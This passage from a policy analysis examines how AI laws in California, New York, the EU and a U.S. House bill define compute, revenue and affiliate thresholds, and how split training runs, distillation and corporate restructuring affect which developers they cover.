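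Many more models reach 10^25 operations. Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly known models at or above that level, the latest from mid-2025, and 22 more that it thinks are probably below it but can't rule out. More than a year of releases has followed, so the number is certainly higher now.

The number of developers grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. This is a good reason to base a supervisor's budget on the number of companies it expects to cover. If a rule requires a separate audit for every model, the budget has to reflect the number of models instead.

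It can be unclear which companies a threshold covers. *SB 53 FAQs* said in 2025 that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's list instead puts xAI and Anthropic above 10^26, though its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and every OpenAI model for which it gives a figure is below that level. A legislature that wants a reliable forecast would have to ask the developers for their figures.

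The projection also changes the five-developer test. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. If the open-weight developer matched that rate, its largest model would go from 5 × 10^24 operations to 2.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.06 × 10^26 after two. The developer would then cross even the American compute threshold, although its models might be further behind the frontier in capability than they are today.

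### Moving the threshold up or down

Forecasts like these support raising a threshold, but improvements in training methods support lowering it if the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is writing about a possible international ban on training above a threshold, and argues that the threshold must come down if dangerous models become possible below it. The same reasoning applies to a threshold for oversight, although setting it too low does much less harm than under a ban.

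The range from 3 to 60 is too wide for any legislature to write a sensible schedule of reductions into a statute. Someone has to look at the evidence and decide on the reductions, and existing laws and bills give that person very different powers.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication. The official would have to consider inflation, training costs and improvements in algorithms and hardware. But the bill allows only increases, so the official could not lower the compute threshold to cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations if better algorithms made it dangerous.

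One argument for the restriction is that an agency that can lower thresholds can extend its authority to thousands of firms, and investors in small companies would have to account for that. A legislature could address this concern by setting a minimum threshold in the statute, such as 10^25 operations, and requiring longer notice for reductions than for increases. Developers hardly need 180 days' notice of an increase, since it frees them from duties.

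The EU AI Act allows changes in both directions. The European Commission must amend the thresholds when this is necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does so through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the threshold should change with algorithms and hardware, and benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold to keep pace with frontier models, or keep it low and add a capability test.

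California's annual review produces only recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope, according to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Losing that power may not matter much in California. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that active state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when its members agree. ARI concludes that a federal law must let an agency adjust which models and developers it covers. ARI's blueprint would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

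A legislature could avoid most updates by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example as a tenth of it. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only 11 notable models a year are in that range by 2030, compared with 235 in total above 10^26. But one very large run could release every other developer from the law. If a rival trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and the established laboratory in the example would no longer be covered, even though its own model had not changed. A developer planning a run would also need to know its competitors' plans to predict whether the law would cover it.

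### The dispute over 10^25 and start-ups

These questions became a public argument in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked. David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. In the post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he had already accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of seeking "regulatory capture". By this he meant using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

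Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 46 times as many. At the price used above, 10^25 operations cost about $8 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If compute were the only test, the rule would soon cover many small companies.

Anthropic's framework meets his objection because it also has a company test, which limits it to the largest developers, as Baker Botts notes. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earned $30 million and spent $100 million would be far below the company test's thresholds of $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. In the five-developer test, if Anthropic's company test applies, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations adds only the efficient laboratory, which earns $1 billion a year.

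This answer depends on the draft bill keeping the framework's test, which nobody has confirmed. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the draft put even light duties on every developer above 10^25, as California's law does at 10^26.

His "eventually" could mean only a few years. A start-up whose AI revenue triples each year goes from $30 million to $810 million in three years, though by then few people would call it a start-up. Inflation would also slowly lower the real value of the dollar thresholds, and it isn't clear who could change them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft's rulemaking provisions "almost nonexistent" in comments quoted by Zvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. If that is true of the coverage thresholds, changing them would take an act of Congress.

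Most of the safety advocates Zvi quoted thought the draft was too weak, and they criticized its enforcement powers and its override of state law. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would address Sacks's question about the frontier but exempt efficient laboratories that use less compute. Indexing the dollar figures to inflation and letting an agency adjust them would protect start-ups without exempting those laboratories.

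## Splitting training runs and distilling covered models

A developer can benefit from computation that somebody else performed, either by continuing to train an existing model or by training a new model on an existing one's outputs. A law with a compute threshold must specify how much of that earlier computation counts and who is responsible for the total. Developers do both for ordinary commercial reasons, so the law would need these rules even if no company wanted to avoid it. Where the rules are unclear, a company that wants to avoid the law will choose the interpretation that counts the least computation.

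### When one firm continues another's model

Suppose firm A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights. Firm B, which has no connection with A, trains the model further with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, but neither firm performed that many.

SB 53 is fairly clear about the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the statute, shows that the total includes the original training run and any later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The sentence doesn't require the same developer to have done the original run. B's lawyers might argue that "the developer" limits the count to B's own work, but those words describe the modifications. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also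 thinks the statute seems to count the compute behind a base model.

The law is less clear about B. A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model for which it "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute, and B has used only 6 × 10^25 operations. On the most natural reading, B has made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. A is not one either, because its model is below the threshold, so nobody has to publish a report on the finished model or tell the state about an accident. California could argue that B "used" A's compute by starting from A's weights, but that is a less natural reading of the law.

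New York copied California's definitions but added that a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's list of definitions has no such phrase. If A and B planned the division together, New York could treat them as a single person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but it could not do so if B had simply downloaded A's model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* restates the EU's one-third rule, under which B becomes a provider (the AI Act's term for the responsible developer) if it adds more than a third of A's compute. A third is 2 × 10^25, and B used three times that. A's model was already above the European threshold of 10^25, so B takes on every duty for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. B's technical documentation has to cover only its own changes.

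B would also be covered if both firms had used a tenth as much compute. A's model would then be below the European threshold, but B's would total 1.2 × 10^25, because the Commission includes the compute behind any weights a model starts from. A could not use the one-third test to treat its own later work as a separate model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that anything the original provider adds is part of the same model.

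Casper and colleagues would add all of A's compute to B's if B bought the model or developed it in partnership with A, but not if B downloaded it for free, because anyone else could start from the same place. They define a developer to include companies in a formal partnership, so that partners can't divide a run by publishing a half-trained model for one another to pick up. That definition depends on a contract between the firms, and a regulator would have more trouble proving an informal understanding.

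| Rule | Compute counted for B's model | Does the rule cover B? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Probably not, because B itself used 6 × 10^25 |
| New York, as amended | 1.2 × 10^26 | Probably only if A and B acted in concert |
| European Commission's guidelines | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes, because B added more than a third |
| Casper and colleagues, free download | 6 × 10^25 | No, if the threshold is 10^26 |
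| Casper and colleagues, purchase or partnership | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes, if the threshold is 10^26 |

Holding B responsible for the whole total could cover companies that do very little AI development. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He thinks Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. The words "has used" make that unlikely under SB 53, but it could happen under a law without them. If the law instead ignores the base model, firms such as Cursor and Harvey, which build applications on other companies' models, could offer products near the frontier with little oversight.

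Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting coverage to companies with a substantial AI development business. This compromise is sensible but needs a definition of "substantial". He would have California's Department of Technology make the change, but SB 53 only lets the department recommend changes to the legislature. The New York office that supervises developers has broad rulemaking power, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so it might be able to settle some of these questions itself.

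### Small additions and unknown totals

A rule based on the share of compute added works badly when a small addition makes a model much more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos chose this figure because performance improved by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, once fine-tuning reached 14.4%.

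Reasoning training makes any such percentage look too high. The training that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at mathematics than its base model took only about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If B gave A's model a similar course of training, it would use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the Commission's one-third threshold of 2 × 10^25. B would therefore not become a provider in Europe, although its model might be far better at mathematics than A's.

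The Commission may have some room to act in such a case. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the one-third figure is a way of judging whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying question. The Commission says it will still assess individual cases. But it has told companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it has defined by the one-third figure. A company that relied on that assurance would have reason to complain if the Commission applied a different test.

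B may also be unable to find out how much compute A used. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose the figure for Qwen. Freshfields explains that if a firm in Europe doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For A's model, this is one-sixth of what B could add if it knew the true figure. B therefore has a reason to ask A for the number, and A can make its model more attractive to other developers by publishing it. SB 53 has no fallback, so a company in California might not be able to tell whether its model had crossed the threshold.

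Developers can also enlarge an earlier model by adding parameters to it and continuing to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, and they propose that regulators take the saving into account. But if enlarging a model takes 5 × 10^25 operations, training the larger model from scratch could take anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26, a range that extends well above and below the American threshold. The experiments behind the estimate were also not designed to measure such savings. Adding the compute of the original run to that of the enlargement is less ambitious but much easier to defend in court.

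### Dividing the work between suppliers

Splitting a training run among several computing suppliers leaves each supplier with less information about the run, but it does not change the total that counts toward the legal threshold. SB 53 and the EU rules both count the operations used to train a model, whoever owns the chips.

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. From this it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example could perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, but at 40% utilization they would perform 6.2 × 10^25. The provider therefore couldn't tell from its records alone whether the customer had crossed the American threshold.

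The provider often can't tell what the chips were doing, either. Patterns in power use and network traffic may suggest a large training run, but they don't show whether the customer trained one model or three. If a customer uploads existing weights, the provider doesn't know how much compute went into them. It also can't see what the customer does at another provider or in the customer's own data center. If the customer divided the same job equally between two providers, each would calculate a maximum of 7.8 × 10^25 operations and have no reason to think the customer had crossed 10^26.

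A regulator could add the two figures if both providers reported them and it could match the accounts to one customer. It would still need the developer's training records to learn how much of the rented time went into a particular model. According to the 2026 paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, new training methods could let developers spread frontier-scale training over scattered hardware. The paper recommends that regulators respond with whistleblower protections, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

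### Several models in place of one

A developer can also divide a system into several models that work together. For example, it could train four models separately, each with 4 × 10^25 operations, and use a program to send each question to the most suitable one. Training all four would take 1.6 × 10^26 operations, but SB 53 applies its threshold to "a foundation model", so each would stay below it. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total would be above the threshold, because its experts are parts of a single model.

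Each of the four models would have to learn grammar and general knowledge separately, so much of the training would repeat the same work. A developer would probably get a better product from one model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations than from four much smaller ones, unless the tasks were very different.

If the models were specialized enough, some might fall outside the law altogether. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also exclude narrow models. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text and exceeds the indicative level of 10^23. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather are not general-purpose either. But a system that can hold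 a conversation about anything usually needs at least one general model.

Adding up the compute of related models would close this gap, but the law would have to count a shared base model only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations and makes four specialized versions, using another 10^25 for each. Under SB 53, each version's total is 4 × 10^25. Those totals add up to 1.6 × 10^26, although the developer performed only 7 × 10^25 operations.

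A legislature would also have to say which models belong together. Casper and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models combined with other software for a specific task. That definition would cover the four models behind the routing program, but most companies often connect models. A search engine might use one model to interpret a query, another to rank pages and a third to write a summary. The total for "the system" would depend on where an engineer or a lawyer drew its boundary. Measuring the company's total spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, avoids that problem.

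### Teachers and students

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A language model gives a score to every token that might come next. Ordinary training compares the student's scores with the token that actually followed in the text, while distillation compares them with all the teacher's scores. The teacher might give "doctor" 60%, "physician" 30% and "banana" almost nothing, so from one example the student learns which other words would have been reasonable.

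Because each example teaches the student more, the student needs less training. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training BERT. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the same ratio might not hold for a frontier model. But the example shows that a student can take far less compute to train than the teacher its abilities came from.

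Outside firms usually can't see a teacher model's full set of scores, but they can still train a student model on the text the teacher generates, which is a form of synthetic data. Microsoft did this with phi-4, using OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o to produce training material.

Suppose a teacher model has 500 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer uses it to train a student model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the student takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The teacher also has to score all 20 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, which takes another 2 × 10^25 operations. Running the teacher therefore takes nearly three times as much compute as training the student.

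| What the law counts | Total | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the American 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 7.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The student, plus running the teacher | 2.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| These, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 5.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| These, plus all of the teacher's training | 3.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Counting only the student is easy, and the student's developer has all the records. But the resulting figure is about one-fortieth of the teacher's and is a poor guide to what the student can do.

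It is reasonable to also count the compute used to run the teacher, because the developer ran it to train the student. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data probably requires this, although it does not mention a teacher's scores. SB 53 does not address this. A lawyer could argue that the student is not a modification of a "preceding" model, because it is a new set of weights. That argument would be weaker if the developer had made the student by cutting down the teacher's weights.

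Counting a share of the teacher's training compute means someone must choose the share. A developer that divides the compute equally among the teacher's students can lower each student's total by making more of them. Counting all of it toward every student avoids this, but then a small model for a mobile phone would exceed 10^26 operations if its teacher were large enough. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators instead allow for distillation reducing the compute a student needs by a factor of up to about ten. Multiplying the student's own compute by ten gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations in this example. This does not require the teacher's records, but the actual reduction will vary between students.

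When the two models belong to different companies, the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took. Casper and colleagues would let the developer use the price of the outputs it buys and the market value of computing to estimate the compute behind them. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the law. A bill for $5 million of another company's outputs is easy to audit, even if nobody outside the company selling them knows how many operations the money paid for.

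Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how much a narrow count can leave out. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but they say V3 learned a great deal from R1, a more powerful model whose training cost was not included in that figure. DeepSeek's original paper on R1 did not give its development costs.

### What New York's distillation clause did

New York briefly had the law that addressed distillation most directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The definition also included any model distilled from one of these if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

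The New York State Senate's earlier draft covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little it cost to train, and used the $5 million figure to define a "large developer". Cooley describes this arrangement as the original law, but the final bill had moved the figure to the distillation clause. The change exempted distilled models that cost very little to train, such as small research models.

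At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly one twenty-eighth of the main threshold. The student in the example, with 7.2 × 10^24 operations, would have cost about $10 million to train, which is above the floor. The law considered only the final training run, so the cost of running the teacher to produce training material would not have counted toward the $5 million.

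The clause's definitions also left gaps. It covered only "supervised" learning, in which a model imitates given answers, so a developer might have argued that it excluded reinforcement learning scored by a larger model. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which would have required testing. The teacher itself had to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a student distilled from another student would not have been covered, even if it was nearly as capable as the original teacher.

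A more serious limit was that the law's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. If a start-up had spent $6 million distilling a competitor's frontier model, the student would have counted as a frontier model, but the start-up would have had no duties until it had trained about 17 such students at that cost. In practice, the clause mainly extended large companies' duties to their own distilled models.

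Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that removed the clause, according to Cooley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies the amending bill as S8828. The new definition, taken from California's, lets companies follow both states' laws together, but it no longer mentions distillation, a problem that California had left open. Curl had suggested in December that California might need to start counting the teacher model's compute.

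Under both laws, a large developer that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations remains covered, however many students it makes. It still needs a safety framework for the teacher and must summarize for the state the risks of using the teacher internally. But it has to publish a report only when it makes a frontier model available to others. If it keeps the teacher to itself and sells only students trained with less than 10^26 operations, it never has to publish a report, even on the models the public uses.

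Distillation can give a student model its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer leaves the teacher's refusals out of the training data, the student may answer questions that the teacher would refuse, so testing the teacher is no substitute for testing the student.

### Ordinary distillation and evasion

Most distillation has an obvious business purpose. Small models answer faster and cost less to run, so a company that has paid for one very large model can use it to make several cheaper products. Epoch AI says this is increasingly standard practice among leading laboratories. Meta, for example, distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

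The same is true of building on other companies' models. A small firm that fine-tunes an open model is usually trying to avoid the cost of training its own, and would do so even if there were no law. The firm's motive does not change the legal result under SB 53, because the statute counts computing operations.

Distilling a competitor's model without permission may break a contract, but that alone does not make it an attempt to avoid a safety law. The developer may just want a good model at a low price. Permission also doesn't affect the danger, since a student model would have the same abilities whether its developer bought the teacher's outputs or took them. A regulator would need other evidence of evasion, such as internal messages about the threshold, or a decision to split a training run even though this made the model worse and saved no money except on compliance.

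Curl warns that developers could use both routes to get around SB 53 but does not name one that has. Epoch AI and Casper et al. also describe gaps in the count but give no case of a developer using them to escape a safety law. Their closest example is DeepSeek-V3, but it concerns a cost figure that DeepSeek published, not a claim to be exempt from regulation. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers are not doing this, because California's law has applied only since January 2026 and a developer that considers itself below the threshold does not have to tell the state how it reached that conclusion.

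## Restructuring companies to stay below a threshold

A developer can restructure without changing its models or its business, for example by having one company in a group train a model while another collects the revenue. This would be an easy way to avoid a threshold if a law tested each company separately, so the state laws and the FRONTIER Act add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. How much a group can still gain by reorganizing depends on who counts as an affiliate and which tests include affiliates.

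### Dividing a laboratory into four companies

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $800 million a year from customers and spends $1.2 billion a year developing AI. Its owners split it into four companies under a parent with no other business.

| Company | Has it trained a frontier model? | Revenue from customers | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training company, which rents the chips and runs the training | Yes | $0 | $700 million |
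| Research company, which employs the scientists | Arguable | $0 | $500 million |
| Model company, which owns the weights | No | $0 | $0 |
| Sales company, which sells access to the model | No | $800 million | $0 |
| Whole group | Yes | $800 million | $1.2 billion |

Without an affiliate rule, none of the four companies would be a large frontier developer in California, because the training company has no customers and the sales company has never trained a model. None would meet a test of $1 billion in annual spending either. With the affiliate rule, the training company is large because the law counts the group's $800 million in annual revenue. At constant rates, the group would take in $2.4 billion and spend $3.6 billion over 36 months, which would also put the training company in the FRONTIER Act's large tier.

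Companies in a group usually charge one another for services, and the state laws do not say how to treat these payments. Suppose a group earns $400 million from customers, and its sales company pays $150 million of that to its model company in royalties. Adding up each company's gross revenue gives $550 million, above the $500 million threshold. Consolidated accounts, which leave out payments within a group, would show $400 million. A statute could settle this by specifying consolidated revenue.

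California and New York count affiliates when they decide whether a frontier developer is large, but not when they decide whether a company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Two sister companies that each did half of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could therefore argue in California, as unrelated firms could, that neither had used enough compute to be covered. New York could answer that they had acted in concert. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has slightly better wording than California's for this case. It covers an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the model definition, and that definition includes the original run, so the sister company that finished the model would probably be covered.

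Even when the group's revenue counts, the duties belong to the company that trained the model. If that company rents its chips and owns nothing, the state may have trouble collecting a penalty from it. It is also unclear which company must publish a report when a separate sales company in the group releases the model. The report is due when a frontier developer makes a model available to "a third party". The training company could argue that it gave the model only to a sister company, and the sales company could argue that it is not a frontier developer. A court might well reject these arguments as wordplay, but a legislature could prevent the dispute by requiring the report from every affiliate that offers the model.

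### What counts as control

California and New York define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, but neither law defines control. Four kinds of power could count as control, and different people often hold them.

Majority ownership is the simplest form of control over a company. Voting rights can differ from ownership, because some companies issue shares with extra votes. If a founder holds 20% of a company's shares and each carries ten votes, while every other share carries one, the founder has about 71% of the votes. A person or organization may also have the right to appoint most of the directors without owning most of the shares. A contract can also give an outsider influence. For example, a cloud provider might be an AI laboratory's only source of chips, hold a veto over its budget and have the right to end the arrangement at short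 notice.

Federal securities rules define an affiliate in nearly the same way, and they define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means. A court interpreting the state laws would probably use that definition of control. It would cover the founder and whoever appoints the board, and it could cover the cloud provider if its veto let it run the laboratory in practice. Because the test sets no ownership percentage, a company with a complicated set of investors may not know who controls it until a court decides.

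A rule that counted only majority ownership would be easier to apply, but investors could avoid it by holding 49.9% of a laboratory and securing the rest of their influence by contract. The broader definition, which also counts control by contract, makes avoidance harder because a group that wants to exclude a laboratory's revenue from the count has to give up control of it. For example, the group could distribute the laboratory's shares to thousands of its own shareholders, which would leave the two companies with many of the same owners but no common controller.

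Common control can also come from one person. New York's definition of a person includes an individual, so a laboratory and an advertising company controlled by the same individual are affiliates even if they do no business together. The laboratory then has to count the advertising company's revenue. One reason to count it is that the owner could use money from one company to pay for the other.

New York's original law set a test of $100 million in compute spending and did not mention affiliates, so two sister companies that spent $90 million each might both have stayed below it. Morrison Foerster explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, including its affiliate rule.

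### Control "through an intermediary"

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate omits the phrase "directly or indirectly", which the state laws use, and mentions only control "through an intermediary". It requires an intermediary even for companies that share a controller.

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over 36 months, it has earned $30 million and spent $700 million on AI. Its parent owns all of its shares and has never trained a frontier model. In the same period, the parent has earned $9 billion and spent $500 million on AI. Together they have $9.03 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending, enough for the large tier. But read literally, the bill does not make the parent an affiliate, because it owns the developer directly, with no intermediary company. The developer alone is below both the revenue and spending thresholds, and the parent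 is not a frontier developer, so neither falls in the large tier.

If the parent put an empty holding company between itself and the developer, the parent would become an affiliate and the developer would count as large. The literal reading thus covers groups with this extra layer but not groups without it. Sister companies are harder to classify. If one parent directly owns both a developer and a retailer, the government could argue that the parent is the intermediary between them. The retailer's revenue would then count, but the parent's would not.

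A court would have good reasons to reject the literal reading. There is no plausible reason to count a grandparent company but not a parent. Elsewhere, the bill bases the list of owners a developer must disclose partly on whether its "ultimate parent" is publicly traded, which suggests that the drafters expected parents to matter. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A judge who consults such statements would find this one hard to reconcile with an exemption for subsidiaries of very large companies.

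The developer, for its part, could point out that the state laws already contained the words "directly or indirectly" and that Congress left them out. Many American judges give more weight to a statute's words than to its sponsors' aims, and correct a drafting error only when it is obvious what the legislature meant to write. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. That could help the developer because the bill also uses the word "affiliate" in the part on emergency orders, and willfully violating one of those orders could mean up to ten years in prison.

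The government would probably win, but a developer could delay complying for a long time while the courts decided. The bill has not left committee, and its sponsors could fix the problem by copying the states' wording.

### Microsoft, Inflection and SpaceX

Several AI companies already have structures that would be hard to classify under these definitions. The companies adopted them for commercial reasons, and nothing suggests they were trying to stay below an AI law's threshold.

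After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of its for-profit company, supplied it with computing power and received a share of its revenue. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held a stake of similar size and kept the right to appoint the for-profit company's directors. Under the state laws, the Foundation is probably an affiliate, because whoever chooses the directors can normally direct the company, while Microsoft probably is not. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered a similar question and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. The authority examined the same mixture of investment, computing supply and contracts, although British merger law is no guide to what "control" means in California.

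Microsoft and OpenAI are each so large that their relationship doesn't affect whether a threshold covers either of them. A similar relationship could determine whether a smaller laboratory is covered. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that gave a 27% stake to a cloud company with $200 billion in revenue would be a large frontier developer if the cloud company controlled it, and far below the threshold if not.

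Revenue sharing can also lower a laboratory's reported revenue without any change of ownership. Suppose customers pay $1 billion for access to a laboratory's model through a cloud company, and the laboratory keeps 40%. If the cloud company is the seller and the laboratory only licenses the model to it, the laboratory will usually report $400 million in revenue, which is below the states' threshold. If the laboratory is the seller and pays the cloud company a $600 million commission, it will usually report the full $1 billion, even though it keeps the same $400 million. A law could avoid this difference by counting what customers pay for a developer's models, whoever collects it, but the developer would then need its partners' sales figures.

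In 2024 Microsoft licensed the technology of Inflection, an AI startup, and hired most of its staff. Google licensed the technology of Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and hired its founders and some of its researchers. Neither buyer acquired the company, and both deals came before any of the state laws. Licenses and employment contracts do not normally give the buyer control of the company left behind, so Inflection and Character.AI probably do not count as affiliates of the buyers.

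An affiliate rule depends on control of a company, so it doesn't apply when a company's people and knowledge move to an independent firm. Suppose a laboratory that earns $600 million a year licenses its model to a new, independent firm, and nine-tenths of its researchers move there. The old laboratory is still a large frontier developer and must maintain its safety framework, but few people who understand the framework remain. The new firm has the people most likely to build the next model, but it becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training one above the threshold. Even then, it has no revenue from the previous year, so it has only the lighter duties under the state laws.

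Merger law already covers some deals in which a firm takes on another company's staff without buying the company. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangements with Inflection counted as a merger, because the team and its know-how amounted to a business, and then cleared the deal. An AI law could likewise treat a firm that takes over most of a laboratory's research team, along with rights to its models, as that laboratory's successor. It would be hard to decide how many people make a team, since researchers change jobs often and a firm that hires ten of them from a competitor has not taken over the competitor's business.

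Control is easier to establish in the case of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. A wholly owned subsidiary is an affiliate under the state laws, so xAI would have to count SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellite internet. If SpaceX absorbed xAI completely, the developer and the satellite business would be the same company, and there would be no affiliate to consider.

The state laws count the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the preceding calendar year, but they do not say whether this includes revenue from before the companies became affiliates. If a group with $15 billion in revenue buys a laboratory in February, the laboratory might count as a large developer that day or only from the following January. The wording fits the earlier date better, because the group is an affiliate from the day of the purchase and earned the money in the preceding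 year.

| Arrangement | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Parent owns the developer directly | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| Parent owns the developer through a holding company | Affiliate | Affiliate |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI | Probably an affiliate | Not an affiliate if it appoints the directors itself |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Probably not | Probably not |
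| Microsoft and Inflection, Google and Character.AI | Probably not | Probably not |
| SpaceX and xAI, as parent and subsidiary | Affiliate | Depends on whether another company stands between them |

### Successor firms

A new company has no past revenue or spending, even if it has bought a business that had a lot of both. Suppose a laboratory that earns $2 billion and spends $3 billion a year sells its entire business to a new, unrelated company on January 1, 2027. The new company immediately starts to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer. In California it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, because it had no revenue in 2026.

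The FRONTIER Act's monthly test would shorten the gap. If the Act were fully in force, the new company would pass $50 million in revenue during its first month. Its spending, at $250 million a month, would reach $1 billion at the end of April, and it would count as large on May 1.

If the same owners controlled the old and new companies, the old company's revenue would count as an affiliate's for as long as the old company existed. If the owners dissolved it first, they could argue that a company that no longer exists is nobody's affiliate. Ordinary American company law does little to counter that argument. In a merger, the surviving company takes on the other's obligations, but a company that only buys another's assets usually does not, unless it is a mere continuation of the seller or the sale was a fraud on creditors. Those rules determine who pays a debt, and a court might not use them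 to decide how much revenue a new company had last year.

The federal tax code's gross receipts test, which determines whether a business may use simpler accounting methods, treats any reference to a business as including its predecessors. The same provision in an AI law would count the old company's $2 billion in receipts toward the new company's total from its first day.

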